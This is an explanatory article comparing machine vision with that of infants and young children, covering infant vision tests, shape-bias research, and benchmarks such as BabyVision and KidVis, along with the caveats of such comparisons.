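# How machine vision compares with young children's, and why computer vision has advanced unevenly

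## What young children can see and how machines are compared with them

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video, such as which objects are present, where they are, how they move and how they could be handled. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, with long periods of slow progress and a few rapid advances, and have often measured it against human sight. Young children set a demanding standard, because a child of two or three can spot a shoe under a chair, follow a ball behind the sofa and pick up an unfamiliar kind of cup in an ordinary, untidy room. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 2,876 short questions, found that machines that do well on chart reading and university-level questions still fail at visual tasks that people find easy.

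### Vision from birth to age three

Newborns see so little detail that their eyesight would count as blindness on adult scales, according to the review *Visual Neuropsychology in Development*, though it is good enough for what they need, such as recognising a parent nearby. Infants' sensitivity to contrast is even poorer. At three months it is about 50 times lower than adults', according to *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*.

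The standard test of acuity (the ability to resolve fine detail) relies on infants' untrained tendency to look at a pattern rather than a blank surface. The Teller Acuity Cards are grey cards with stripes on one side. *Clinical usefulness of the teller acuity cards test in preliterate children* describes a procedure in which the examiner holds a card 55 centimetres from the child and watches the child's face through a 4-millimetre peephole, without knowing which side the stripes are on. The examiner then turns the card round and shows it again. If the child's gaze follows the stripes, the examiner moves on to finer ones, and the finest stripes that draw two correct looks give the child's acuity. Neijzen, de Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Reference values for the Teller Acuity Cards II*, pooled five studies that used such cards and found that acuity improved rapidly over roughly the first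 eight months, then more slowly.

A second method uses electrodes on the scalp to record the visual evoked potential, the brain's electrical response to a pattern, so it doesn't depend on the child's behaviour. The review *Assessment of Human Visual Acuity Using Visual Evoked Potential* cites a study in which the smallest detail that produced a response shrank from about six times the adult norm in the first month to about 1.15 times at 36 months.

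Depth perception from two eyes, or stereopsis, starts a little later. The eyes sit a few centimetres apart, so an object falls on slightly different places in the two retinal images, and the brain can use that difference to judge distance. The review *Stereopsis* explains that no infant has this ability at birth because it needs good and similar acuity in both eyes. Brain responses to the difference first appear in evoked potentials at 2 to 4 months of age, and 4-month-olds who are sensitive to it can also use it to perceive a solid shape, according to *Neuroimaging of amblyopia and binocular vision*. Stereopsis doesn't reach adult precision until 6 to 9 years of age.

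Following an object that goes behind a screen takes memory as well as sight. *Development of Visual Motion Perception for Prospective Control* shows eye recordings of infants watching a car that passes behind boxes. A typical 4-month-old follows the car with jumps of the eyes and does not look ahead to where it will come out. A typical 12-month-old follows it smoothly and looks at the far edge of the box before the car gets there. *Tracking of unpredictable moving stimuli by pigeons* also describes how this ability develops in infants. At 3 months, they can keep track of a moving object that is hidden for 0.3 seconds. At 6 months, they learn to anticipate a straight path quickly and a path with a turn more slowly. At 9 months, they predict where an object on a circular path will reappear.

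The age at which infants are found to sort objects into categories depends heavily on the method used. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of 130 awake two-month-olds as they looked at pictures from 12 categories, and obtained usable data from 101. Pictures from the same category produced more similar patterns of brain activity than pictures from different categories, even after corrections for size, elongation, colour and compactness. The patterns also reflected the split between animate and inanimate things, but only weakly at two months, with a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. Looking behaviour does not show that split until about 10 months. Finer categories appear in looking tests between 10 and 19 months, as the French research organisation CNRS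 reports in *What lies behind a baby's eyes*.

Experimenters also test how older infants group objects by setting out a mix of toys and recording the order in which the child touches them. Several touches in a row to toys of one kind suggest that the child groups them together. *Biological Motion Primes the Animate/Inanimate Distinction in Infancy* reviews studies in which 16-month-olds separated dogs from cars by this measure. Children did not yet separate dogs from horses at 18 months, but did at 30 months.

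Children begin to attend to shape in their second year. At around 18 months, they recognise everyday objects reduced to a few simple forms, according to developmental research described in *Do vision models perceive objects like toddlers?* Slightly later, they develop a shape bias, the tendency to classify objects by outline and form rather than texture or colour. From about 20 months, they also begin to use the arrangement of an object's parts, an ability that matures only in later childhood.

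Children learn to handle objects over the same period. Infants begin to reach for slowly moving objects at the same age as for still ones, and they start moving the hand before the target is within reach, aiming for the place where the two will meet. They also learn to turn and open the hand to suit the object, as *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* reports. *Cognitive, motor, and visual development in healthy children* puts sitting at 6 to 7 months, crawling at 8 to 10 and walking at 14 to 18. Between 18 and 24 months, toddlers start turning objects in their hands to view them upright and side-on. So a three-year-old has had a year and a half or more of walking up to things and handling them. These milestones are ages rather than success rates, so they can't be compared directly with a robot's success rate.

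### What infant tests can and cannot show

Most of these ages are inferred from where infants look and for how long. An infant who reliably looks at stripes rather than grey can tell the two apart, but if she looks at neither, she may be unable to see the stripes or may have lost interest.

Habituation extends the method by showing an infant the same thing until her looking declines, then changing something. Renewed looking (dishabituation) means that she noticed the change, but it does not show what she noticed about it. A baby who looks longer at a dog after a series of cats may have a category of cats, or may only have noticed the longer snout, so careful studies vary the pictures within each category. The violation-of-expectation test similarly compares how long infants look at possible and impossible events.

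The choice of measure can also determine the result. *Early Attention to Animacy* reports that 11-month-olds dishabituated at a rate of 28% when the change involved an animate object and 14% when it involved an inanimate one, a statistically significant difference. Looking times in the same experiment differed in the same direction, but not significantly. Measured acuity also depends on the test. *Assessment of Human Visual Acuity Using Visual Evoked Potential* cites work in which evoked potentials gave a value two octaves (four times) finer than preferential looking at two months, but only half an octave finer at twelve months. In *Prenatal exposure to legacy contaminants and visual acuity in Canadian infants*, infants took both tests, and the scores correlated at only 0.2. A machine said to match a two-month-old's acuity could therefore be matching either of two quite different values.

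Reaching and pointing give more information, since the child commits to one object, but they also require more of the child. A failed reach may reflect poor arm control, and a child who points to the wrong picture may not know the word. Brain scans avoid both problems, but the two-month-olds' categories show up in patterns pooled across many infants, and a pattern in the cortex does not prove that the infant can use it yet.

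### From picture to answer, and from picture to movement

The machines in these comparisons are mostly multimodal language models, which take images or video as well as text and answer in text. Software first resizes the picture and cuts it into small square patches. For example, the model in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026), which has no language part, uses pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, cut into 1,024 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. A network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers and adjusts each list using the others, so that the list for a patch showing brown fur includes information about the dog around it. In the common design, a small connecting network then converts these lists into the format the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model processes the picture's lists together with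 the question's and produces its answer one piece of a word at a time.

The language model in this design works from the encoder's lists, not the pixels. If resizing or encoding has destroyed a detail, the model cannot recover it by reasoning, although some systems can return to the original image. A tool-assisted score is a benchmark result from a model that is allowed to run code, for example to crop, enlarge or measure the image. Preparation alone can greatly affect accuracy. *ResVision* (2026), a method that changes how images are resized and inspected, raised the average accuracy of four models on puzzles about fine visual differences from 42% to 78%. A wrong answer may therefore come from the resizing, the encoder, the language model or the wording of the reply, and the score alone is not enough to identify which.

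A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, works in a loop. The camera takes an image, the model computes the next short movement, and the motors carry it out. The camera then takes a new image of the changed scene. Mistakes can therefore build on one another. If a task took 100 movements, each with a 99% chance of success, and no mistake could be repaired, the robot would finish about 37% of the time. Real robots may do better, because the next image can show a cup slipping in time for the robot to correct its grip. They may also do worse, because one bad movement can produce a scene unlike anything in the training data.

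"Can machines see as well as children?" is thus at least three questions, and they can have different answers for one and the same system:

- What can the system do once its training is over?
- How much experience did it need to get there?
- Does it work in an unstructured setting, meaning a place not arranged for the machine, such as a lived-in home, where objects, light and people vary unpredictably?

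Aw and colleagues trained a model on 868 hours of egocentric video, recorded by cameras on children's heads. They equate this to about three months of waking life. The model's good scores on judging depth and motion are relevant to the first two questions, but they do not establish that a robot with this model could clear a table.

### Hazards of comparing children with machines

A model's score can depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on six tasks, after the researchers had tested different prompts. On the vocabulary task, which asks for the picture that matches a word, one small model scored between 48% and 84% depending on the prompt, and did worst when told to reason step by step. The researchers chose one plain prompt for every model, which is fair between models but doesn't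 show how well each could have done with its own best prompt.

The children in that study did not all answer the same questions, either. To spare them boredom and frustration, the test chose questions to suit each child's level. The researchers then gave each child an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $\delta$, and modelled the chance of a correct answer as

$$P = \frac{e^{\theta-\delta}}{1+e^{\theta-\delta}}.$$

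A child whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and a child one unit above it about 73% of the time. (The version in use also allows for lucky guesses.) Tan and colleagues used the fitted values to estimate how every child would have done on every question. The models answered each question at least ten times, with the answer options reshuffled. The comparison therefore sets partly estimated percentages for children against percentages counted from the models' actual answers. This seems reasonable, since answering every question would exhaust six-year-olds, but small gaps between children and models deserve little weight.

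Attention and motivation distort children's scores, mostly downwards. Neijzen and colleagues cite a study in which 17-month-olds scored 0.85 octaves lower on the acuity cards when the tester left out the grey screen that hides the rest of the room. This nearly halved their measured acuity, though their eyes were presumably no worse. Machines can also leave a test unfinished, though not from boredom. *CogArena* (2026) ran multimodal models through interactive psychology experiments, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than the average of a group of cheaper models. Much of its lead came from completing experiments that the cheaper models abandoned, rather than from behaving more like people.

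People and models also often give their answers in different forms. A person solves a maze by drawing a line through it, whereas a language model usually has to describe the route in words. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, a set of picture puzzles, acknowledge that scoring only verbal answers may understate what a model can do visually. *Do vision models perceive objects like toddlers?* avoids language altogether. Where an experimenter would ask a toddler to find the named object, the researchers compute whether the model's numerical representation of a realistic picture is closer to its representation of a simplified version of the same object than to that of a different one. This lets them test models that have no language, but the toddlers took a different test, in older studies with other pictures. For shape bias, the researchers assume that children would have done about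 as well on the new pictures.

Comparisons between machine and human vision often include no children. A "human baseline" usually means adults, who are easier to recruit, sit still and follow written instructions, but a model that does worse than adults does not necessarily do worse than a three-year-old. *HumanSightBench* requires researchers to establish whether people can solve a task separately from whether models fail it. Aw and colleagues used no human scores for their main vision tests. They expected people to score close to the maximum on such everyday tasks, and used the best systems trained on human-labelled examples as a substitute. They also recorded the order in which their model's abilities emerged during training (depth first, picking out whole objects last), and they acknowledge that checking this order against children's development will require matched tests for children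 and models.

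## Recognising objects from their shape

Recognising objects from shape is one of the more direct ways to compare toddlers with models, because researchers can remove the colour and surface detail from a picture and show what is left to both.

### How toddlers learn that names go with shapes

In *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, Yee, Jones and Smith (2012) gave 55 children aged 18 to 24 months three tasks. In each, an experimenter put three things on a tray and asked the child for one of them by name. One task used colour photographs of familiar things such as a pizza, a truck and a hammer. Another used "shape caricatures" of the same things, grey Styrofoam models that kept only the main parts, as two to four simple volumes in their proper places. The last task measured shape bias with made-up objects. The experimenter showed the child one object, said "This is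 a dax", and offered three others, one that matched the dax in shape, one in colour and one in texture. A child with a shape bias hands over the one with the same shape.

The children did best with the photographs, less well with the caricatures and worst with the dax. The number of nouns a child could say predicted the caricature and dax scores, and age did not significantly improve the prediction. Yee and colleagues then tested ten other children every three weeks from 18 months of age. At first they chose the right caricature 53% of the time and the object with the dax's shape 50% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. By their last session they had reached 83% and 69%. On average they passed the caricature task about four weeks before the dax task, and only one child passed them in the opposite order. With so few children, the difference in timing narrowly missed statistical significance,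 but the larger group's scores fit the same order.

Children recognise caricatures before they succeed at the dax task, even though a caricature is an abstraction and the right answer in the dax task is an exact copy of the dax's shape. The dax task also requires them to know that shape, rather than colour or texture, decides what a thing is called. Yee and colleagues favour the explanation that children first learn what all chairs have in common, or all trucks, or all hats. After learning enough such categories, they notice that things with the same name usually have the same shape.

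That generalisation makes new names much easier to learn. A new word spoken over a new object could refer to its colour, its material or its handle. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) lists the shape bias among the assumptions that let people learn words from very few examples. Experiments also provide evidence that the bias speeds up learning. *Beyond modeling abstractions* describes a study in which 17-month-olds who were trained intensively on names for groups of same-shaped objects developed a shape bias earlier than usual, and their vocabularies grew far more than those of a control group.

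In *Beyond the Shape of Things*, researchers instead taught infants to extend names according to what objects do. The infants had learned the rule by 19 months, but their vocabularies grew no faster than the control group's. The control infants already extended names by shape without being taught, so infants taught an equally useful rule would have had no advantage over them. Other properties may therefore also be good guides to names, even if shape is the handiest.

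Toddlers also change which aspects of shape they use to recognise objects. *Event-related potentials during word mapping to object shape predict toddlers' vocabulary size* reviews a study in which children with small vocabularies recognised objects better when the local details were right, even if the overall shape was wrong. Children with large vocabularies did better when the overall shape was right, even without the details. The paper also reviews a study in which 18- to 30-month-olds used the arrangement of parts to match objects they knew, but used only the shapes of the parts to match new ones.

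### Eight objects in five versions

Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* describes a test that gives children and models the same material. Sheybani, Smith and colleagues released it in 2024 under the name ModelVsBaby. A child hears the name of an object and picks the matching item from a small set. The test covers eight familiar categories, each in five versions:

- realistic photographs;
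- silhouettes, which keep the outline and remove everything inside it;
- "geons", which replace the object with simple solid parts, much like the Styrofoam caricatures;
- blurred pictures, which keep only coarse structure;
- feature patches, which show isolated scraps of detail.

The children recognised silhouettes about as well as realistic photographs, so they needed little more than the outline. They did worse on the other three versions, including geons. In an earlier study cited by Yee and colleagues, however, two-year-olds recognised caricatures as well as detailed toys. The difference may arise because solid models are easier to recognise than pictures of them.

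Larger models generally did better on the test, but their performance depended strongly on the version of the test. *Do vision models perceive objects like toddlers?* cites the ModelVsBaby results as suggesting that two-year-olds perform about as well as CLIP, a family of models that learn by matching images with their captions.

### A cat in elephant skin

A correct answer to an ordinary photograph doesn't show which clue produced it. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues published a test that sets shape and texture against each other. Software redraws a photograph of one thing with the surface of another, which can give, for example, a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. "Cat" and "elephant" both count as correct, and the shape bias is the share of correct answers that follow the shape:

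$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape choices}}{\text{shape choices}+\text{texture choices}}$$

If a network classifies 100 such pictures and answers "cat" for 20, "elephant" for 60 and something else for 20, its shape bias is 20/(20 + 60), or 0.25. A child who answers "cat" for 75, "elephant" for 10 and something else for 15 has a shape bias of 75/(75 + 10), or 0.88.

*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* compared 146 children and nine adults with five networks. The value for real 4- to 6-year-olds was also 0.88, and all the age groups scored between about 0.88 and 0.97. The networks scored lower, including one trained on 3.6 billion images.

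Geirhos and colleagues tested convolutional networks, which build up their analysis of an image from small neighbouring regions. Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, relied on texture more often than shape, as *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) recounts. Another 2019 study, by Barbu and colleagues, also raised doubts about what such networks had learned. They collected photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unexpected places for a test set named ObjectNet. Models that did well on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on it.

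The texture finding is now disputed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the formula for shape bias does not account for how often a model is right. A model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A model's shape bias can therefore rise merely because it gets worse at recognising textures.

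The pictures are also flawed. In one, a bear's outline disappears under the texture of a clock. When Kim and colleagues had 88 people identify the shapes and textures, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the supposed textures preserve colour and pieces of outline. It also argues that the design may have biased people towards shape, since they could match the outline to an icon.

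Kim and colleagues built a cleaner set of 6,000 images and made separate shape and texture pictures from them. They scored each model by how high the right label ranked among all the model's possible answers. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet, had a texture preference of 0.77 on the older pictures and 0.49 on the new ones, which amounts to no preference. The 2019 result therefore shows which clue a network favours when shape and texture conflict, but is a poor guide to how well it can use shape. The gap between children's 0.88 and networks' lower values is also less informative than it looks, because both come from the older kind of picture.

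### Four toddler abilities in two dozen models

In *Do vision models perceive objects like toddlers?*, published in the blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, Arthur Aubret and Jochen Triesch looked for four toddler abilities in about two dozen models. Some of the models had learned from labelled photographs, some from captions or hashtags, and some without labels, by self-supervised learning. Others had trained on images altered to fool them, or on video filmed from the viewpoints of robots and people. Untrained networks with random settings served as a baseline.

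For the first ability, recognising simplified objects (caricatures), Aubret and Triesch compared a model's numerical representations of pictures instead of asking it questions. Many models, trained in quite different ways, matched the estimated level of two-year-olds when the choice was between two caricatures. In a harder version with eight, a model's accuracy on caricatures correlated at 0.78 with its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Recognising caricatures may therefore simply come with being good at recognition in general.

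To test for shape bias, Aubret and Triesch put texture only on the object, whereas in the pictures of Geirhos and colleagues it covers the whole image, so a model must also pick out the object. They then checked whether a model's representation of the object was closer to the same shape in another texture or to another shape in the same texture, much like the choice toddlers face. On common objects, the strongest models reached the estimated level of three-year-olds. One of them, DINOv2, is a self-supervised model trained on images alone, so a shape bias can develop without language, even though vocabulary strongly predicts it in children.

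The result for unfamiliar objects is less certain. Models scored lower on 16 invented shapes than on familiar ones, but so did the untrained network, for which every shape is new. Aubret and Triesch concluded that the invented shapes were inherently harder to match, and multiplied every model's score by 1.334 to compensate, so a raw score of 60% becomes 80%. After this correction, which they describe as naive, one model matched the toddlers and another beat them. Without it, the models compare noticeably less well with toddlers on new shapes than on familiar ones.

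The third ability concerned preferred views. Nobody knows why toddlers turn objects side-on, but perhaps they do so because the side view is the most typical, meaning that it most resembles the object's other views. These models can't pick anything up, so Aubret and Triesch tested whether side views were typical for the models, using scans of real objects, each seen from 24 directions. The stronger a model's shape bias, the more often the side view was typical, with a correlation of 0.86. Yet three-quarter views, which toddlers look at less, were more typical still. The models may lack something toddlers have, or toddlers may choose side views for some other reason.

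The models did worst on the test of how parts are arranged, which used silhouettes of nine kinds of animal. Some were "Frankenstein" versions, with the upper half facing the wrong way but the outlines still joined up. A model that relies on where the parts are should find these harder to match to a normal silhouette of the same animal, but the models' accuracy barely fell. Only models trained on very large collections of loosely labelled images were significantly more sensitive to the arrangement than BagNet-9, a network that analyses patches of 9 by 9 pixels and cannot register the overall arrangement. Every model was less sensitive than adults. Aubret and Triesch know of no toddlers who have taken this test, but they presume that toddlers would also beat the models.

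Three models trained on robot and first-person video, the material closest to a toddler's own experience, did poorly throughout.

### What recent vision encoders can do

A different test of arrangement gives a much better picture of the strongest models. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used an image generator to make pairs of pictures out of the same 16 square pieces. In one order the pieces form a wolf, for instance, and in another an elephant. The pieces themselves can't tell the two apart. A model gets credit only if it identifies both pictures, which would happen about once in 81 tries by guessing among the nine categories. The researchers tested 86 models, and the highest scores approached the human one. These are some of the results:

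| Model | Training material | Pairs with both pictures right |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | labelled photographs | 3% |
| ResNet-50 | labelled photographs | 17% |
| ViT-B/16 | labelled photographs | 24% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with text | 78% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | images with text | 78% |

ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP model are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76% and 75%, so the large difference between them did not show up on this measure. Shape bias is not a good substitute for the anagram score either, because training on restyled pictures raised shape bias considerably but raised the anagram score little or not at all.

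Doshi and colleagues also examined how DINOv2 solves the anagrams by interfering with its attention, the mechanism through which patches of the image influence one another. When they let each patch draw only on its close neighbours, the score dropped sharply, especially when they did this in the middle layers of the network. The score hardly changed when they let each patch draw only on patches further away. DINOv2 therefore combines information from across the whole image.

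But DINOv2 was also among the models Aubret and Triesch tested, none of which matched adults on the Frankenstein animals. The two tests probably measure different things. The wolf and the elephant in an anagram differ only in arrangement, whereas a Frankenstein animal keeps its ears and legs, so a model can match it by those alone. The best encoders seem able to use arrangement when they have no other clue, but still rely on a local clue when there is one.

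Newer tests have also found more evidence of a shape preference in models. Using their cleaner pictures, Kim and colleagues found a significant preference for shape in all six encoders they tested from the DINOv2 family and OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP. Only one of the three OpenCLIP encoders had shown a significant preference for shape on the older pictures.

Children still do well in direct comparisons with vision models. Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, showed 3- to 5-year-olds pictures of objects for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with masking patterns before and after to cut short further processing. Temple University (2025) reports that the children outperformed the best models, except those with more visual experience than a human could ever have.

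Models trained on that scale have largely closed the gap in recognising familiar objects from simplified forms. The strongest also score nearly as well as humans on tasks that can only be solved by using the arrangement of parts. The evidence that they match toddlers on new shapes is weaker, and the evidence that they rely on arrangement as adults do is weaker still.

Machines and children with similar scores can also make different mistakes. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, 4- to 6-year-olds identified only 36% of undistorted clocks, against 97% for adults, but in categories they knew well, they recognised noisy pictures almost as well as adults did. People of different ages also tended to fail on the same noisy pictures. Their agreement was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with only 0.13 between people and networks. Those networks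 are older than the best encoders in the anagram test, but if the pattern persists, a machine with a five-year-old's score could miss objects that most five-year-olds would name.

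## Comparing shapes, tracing lines and picturing solids

Some of the visual tasks children face don't depend on knowing what anything is called, such as finding the jigsaw piece that fits a gap, following one lead through a tangle of cables, or working out how many blocks a tower contains when some are hidden behind others. At the beginning of 2026, multimodal language models did very badly on puzzles of this kind. Within about half a year, their best scores came close to those of adults, though much of the early gain came from letting the models run code on the picture.

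### Puzzles that need few words

A model can do well on many visual tests while making little use of the images. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which models scored 42.9% on MMMU, a collection of university-level questions about images, without seeing the images. They designed BabyVision, a test published in January 2026, to make this harder. They took their task types from textbooks for children under 12 and from standardised tests of visual development, chose about 100 typical images, and searched the internet for similar ones. They excluded pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. For each remaining picture, an annotator wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution, and two experts had to agree on both the answer and the reasoning.

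The result is 388 questions of 22 types in four groups:

- fine discrimination, such as finding two identical figures among many similar ones;
- visual tracking, such as following a line or solving a maze;
- spatial perception, such as counting stacked blocks or picturing a folded sheet of paper;
- pattern recognition, such as choosing the next figure in a series.

Only 135 of the questions are multiple choice. If each had four options, a model that guessed on these and got the rest wrong would score about 9%.

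Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, worked through the whole set and averaged 94.1%. Chen and colleagues gave the same questions to twelve multimodal models, three times each. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 49.7%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 managed 14.2%. The best model with freely downloadable weights, a large version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, reached 22.2%. Scores on individual tasks varied much more (all figures are percentages):

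| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting stacked blocks | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 |
| Finding identical figures | 80 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Finding the odd one out | 87.5 | 56.3 | 9.4 | 0 |
| Connecting lines to their ends | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 8.8 |
| Observing crossed lines | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 0 |
| Solving mazes | 95 | 30 | 15 | 8.3 |
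| Picturing folded paper | 95.8 | 50 | 45.8 | 5.6 |
| Continuing logical patterns | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 19.1 |

No model counted the blocks correctly in more than about a fifth of the towers, a task that requires inferring hidden blocks from the visible ones they support. Eight of the twelve models answered no crossed-lines questions correctly in any of the three runs. Gemini did well on those questions but failed most of the puzzles about connecting lines, where GPT-5.2 did better, so a good score on one line-tracing task is a poor predictor of the score on another. Part of this variation may be chance. Each type has about 18 questions on average, so one question is worth five or six percentage points, and only the large differences in the table deserve much weight.

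The models did comparatively well on logical patterns. These puzzles often follow a rule that is easy to put into words, such as "rotate it a quarter turn to the right each time". Once a model has found the rule, it can work out the answer without comparing shapes very precisely.

### Four kinds of mistake

Chen and colleagues illustrate four kinds of failure with puzzles that Gemini got wrong, and they print parts of its written reasoning.

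One problem is the loss of fine detail. In the puzzle, the task is to choose which of four pieces fits a white gap in a structure made of hexagons. Gemini described one piece as having a hexagon sticking out to the right, one as having a "shoulder", one as having a straight edge and one as having a narrow "neck". It chose the piece with the neck, but the right answer was the one with the shoulder. A person would probably compare each outline with the gap directly. Gemini compared descriptions, and differently shaped pieces can fit the same description.

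Another error is losing track of a line. In one puzzle, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini described the cup's line as running down the left side, along the bottom and up to the green bin. It matched the newspaper correctly but swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core, so it must have switched lines somewhere.

Even a small risk of changing lines adds up. Suppose that a model picks the right branch 90% of the time, that a line passes through six crossings, and that one wrong turn leads to the wrong end. The model then reaches the right end with a probability of

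$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53.$$

To succeed 95% of the time, the model would have to be right at more than 99% of the crossings. If the same two lines cross six times, its chance of finishing correctly rises to 63%, because a second wrong turn puts it back on the line it started from, though these extra successes are luck. A model can therefore see fairly well at each crossing and still get a mediocre tracing score, and a modest improvement at the crossings could raise that score a lot.

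In a third puzzle, the task is to work out how a solid looks from the direction of an arrow. Gemini turned the solid into a list of column heights (4, 4, 3, 2) and looked for a matching outline. According to Chen and colleagues, this ignored how the parts lie in depth and which parts hide others. In the last example, a series of octagons with coloured segments, Gemini worked out that the brown pair moves two places anticlockwise at each step. It chose an answer that fitted this rule, but it had followed the colours and missed the change in the structure.

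Chen and colleagues attribute all four to what they call the verbalisation bottleneck. On this view, models turn a picture into something like language before they reason about it. This would preserve "a red car on a road" but lose details that language expresses badly, such as the exact curve of an edge or the precise point where two lines meet.

Some of Chen and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. They trained a small Qwen3-VL model on 1,400 similar puzzles by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its score rose from 13.1% to 17.9% overall and from 23.3% to 45% on completing flat patterns, but fell from 12.3% to 3.5% on connecting lines. They suggest that this training mainly teaches a model to reason at greater length in words, which helps little with following a line.

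Their experiment with image generators is harder to reconcile with this explanation. They adapted 280 of the questions so that a model could answer by drawing on the picture, for example by marking the route through a maze. If words were the main obstacle, drawing should have helped. The best of three generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro, averaged 18.3%, and all three scored zero on mazes and on connecting lines. These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because the questions and scoring differ, and a generator can also fail by drawing badly. But a model that draws the route doesn't have to describe it, so the zeros suggest that something besides language is going wrong.

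Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KidVis*, another set of puzzles, offer another conjecture, that the problem starts earlier, when the software cuts the picture into patches. A continuous line then becomes a row of separate pieces, and the model may jump to a similar-looking piece of another line. The patches can't be the whole problem, because the best encoders in the visual-anagram test cut pictures up in the same way and still combined information from across the image. But an encoder may well recognise the overall arrangement of 16 large pieces and still be bad at following a thin line, which is a much finer task.

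Gemini's written reasoning shows where the answer went wrong but not which component caused the error. Gemini would write much the same text whether its encoder had blurred the crossing or its language model had misused a clear representation of it.

### What the children scored

Chen and colleagues write that models fail on tasks that "even 3-year-olds, can solve effortlessly". They gave a separate selection of 20 questions to children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Each age group had a 45-minute class period. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview consistently scored above that level, and it was about 20 percentage points below the typical six-year-old.

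The three-year-olds did not find the puzzles effortless. If Gemini did about as well on the 20 questions as on the full set, the average three-year-old got fewer than half of the 20 right and the average six-year-old about 70%. Even the adults missed a fifth of the puzzles about identical figures and a similar share of those about unfolding a cube.

This is hardly surprising, since the task types come from material for children up to the age of 12. Reading a metro map and unfolding a cube on paper are school exercises, even if they involve little language. They are also unlike the abilities that appear in the first year of life, such as following a toy that passes behind a box. A toddler who can't trace a printed line may easily follow a cat as it walks under a table. The test conditions may also have held the youngest children back. Three-year-olds can't read the questions, which average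 about 26 words on the full benchmark, so someone must have asked them, and 45 minutes is a long time for children that age to concentrate.

The selection is also small, with only 20 questions. Each is worth five points, so the gap between Gemini and the six-year-olds amounts to four questions. A model that could solve half of all such puzzles would typically score about 11 points above or below 50% on a random 20, because some selections would be easier for it than others. Reducing that uncertainty would require more questions, not more children.

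The comparison does support the conclusion that most leading models of early 2026 did worse than three-year-olds on the same puzzles, and that all of them did worse than six-year-olds. The gap between models and adults is much better established, because it is over 44 points wide and was measured on 388 questions.

### Three children on KidVis

KidVis has ten tasks with 50 multiple-choice questions each. Wang and colleagues based it on theories of visual ability and on clinical tests that assess vision separately from hand control. The tasks include reading clocks, counting the legs of animals that may have an extra one, finding numbers in order in a scrambled grid, spotting a shape hidden among crossing lines, choosing jigsaw pieces and tracing paths. All the pictures are at least 2,048 pixels wide, so wrong answers can't be due to low-resolution originals, although a model's software may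 still shrink the pictures.

The children, aged six and seven, averaged 95.3 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 67.3, the highest of 20 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.5. Wang and colleagues describe the result as an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that a child's everyday skills can be harder for computers than adult reasoning.

However, only three children took the test. They answered 500 questions each, so their own average is fairly precise, but they can't represent six-year-olds in general. If the estimate from BabyVision is roughly right, typical six-year-olds scored about 70% on that test, while these three scored 95% on this one, so "the level of a six-year-old" means very little without the name of the test. Some of the tasks also depend on teaching, since a child who has never learned to read a clock will fail the clock questions even with perfect eyesight.

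Wang and colleagues group the results into six abilities. GPT-5 was weakest at tracking, with 48 points against the children's 96, and strongest at visual memory, with 82 against 96. But every task counts towards two abilities. The tracking score combines path tracing with hidden shapes and the scrambled number grid, and the memory score includes counting body parts. The low tracking score may therefore come partly from poor searching. However, BabyVision, which used different pictures and newer models, also found weaknesses on lines and mazes.

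One body-part question showed a cat with five legs, and models tended to answer that it had four. Wang and colleagues describe this as knowledge overriding perception. This failure differs from losing a line at a crossing, because the extra leg is large and easy to see. A model that makes this mistake could still look competent on ordinary photographs, where prior knowledge nearly always gives the right answer.

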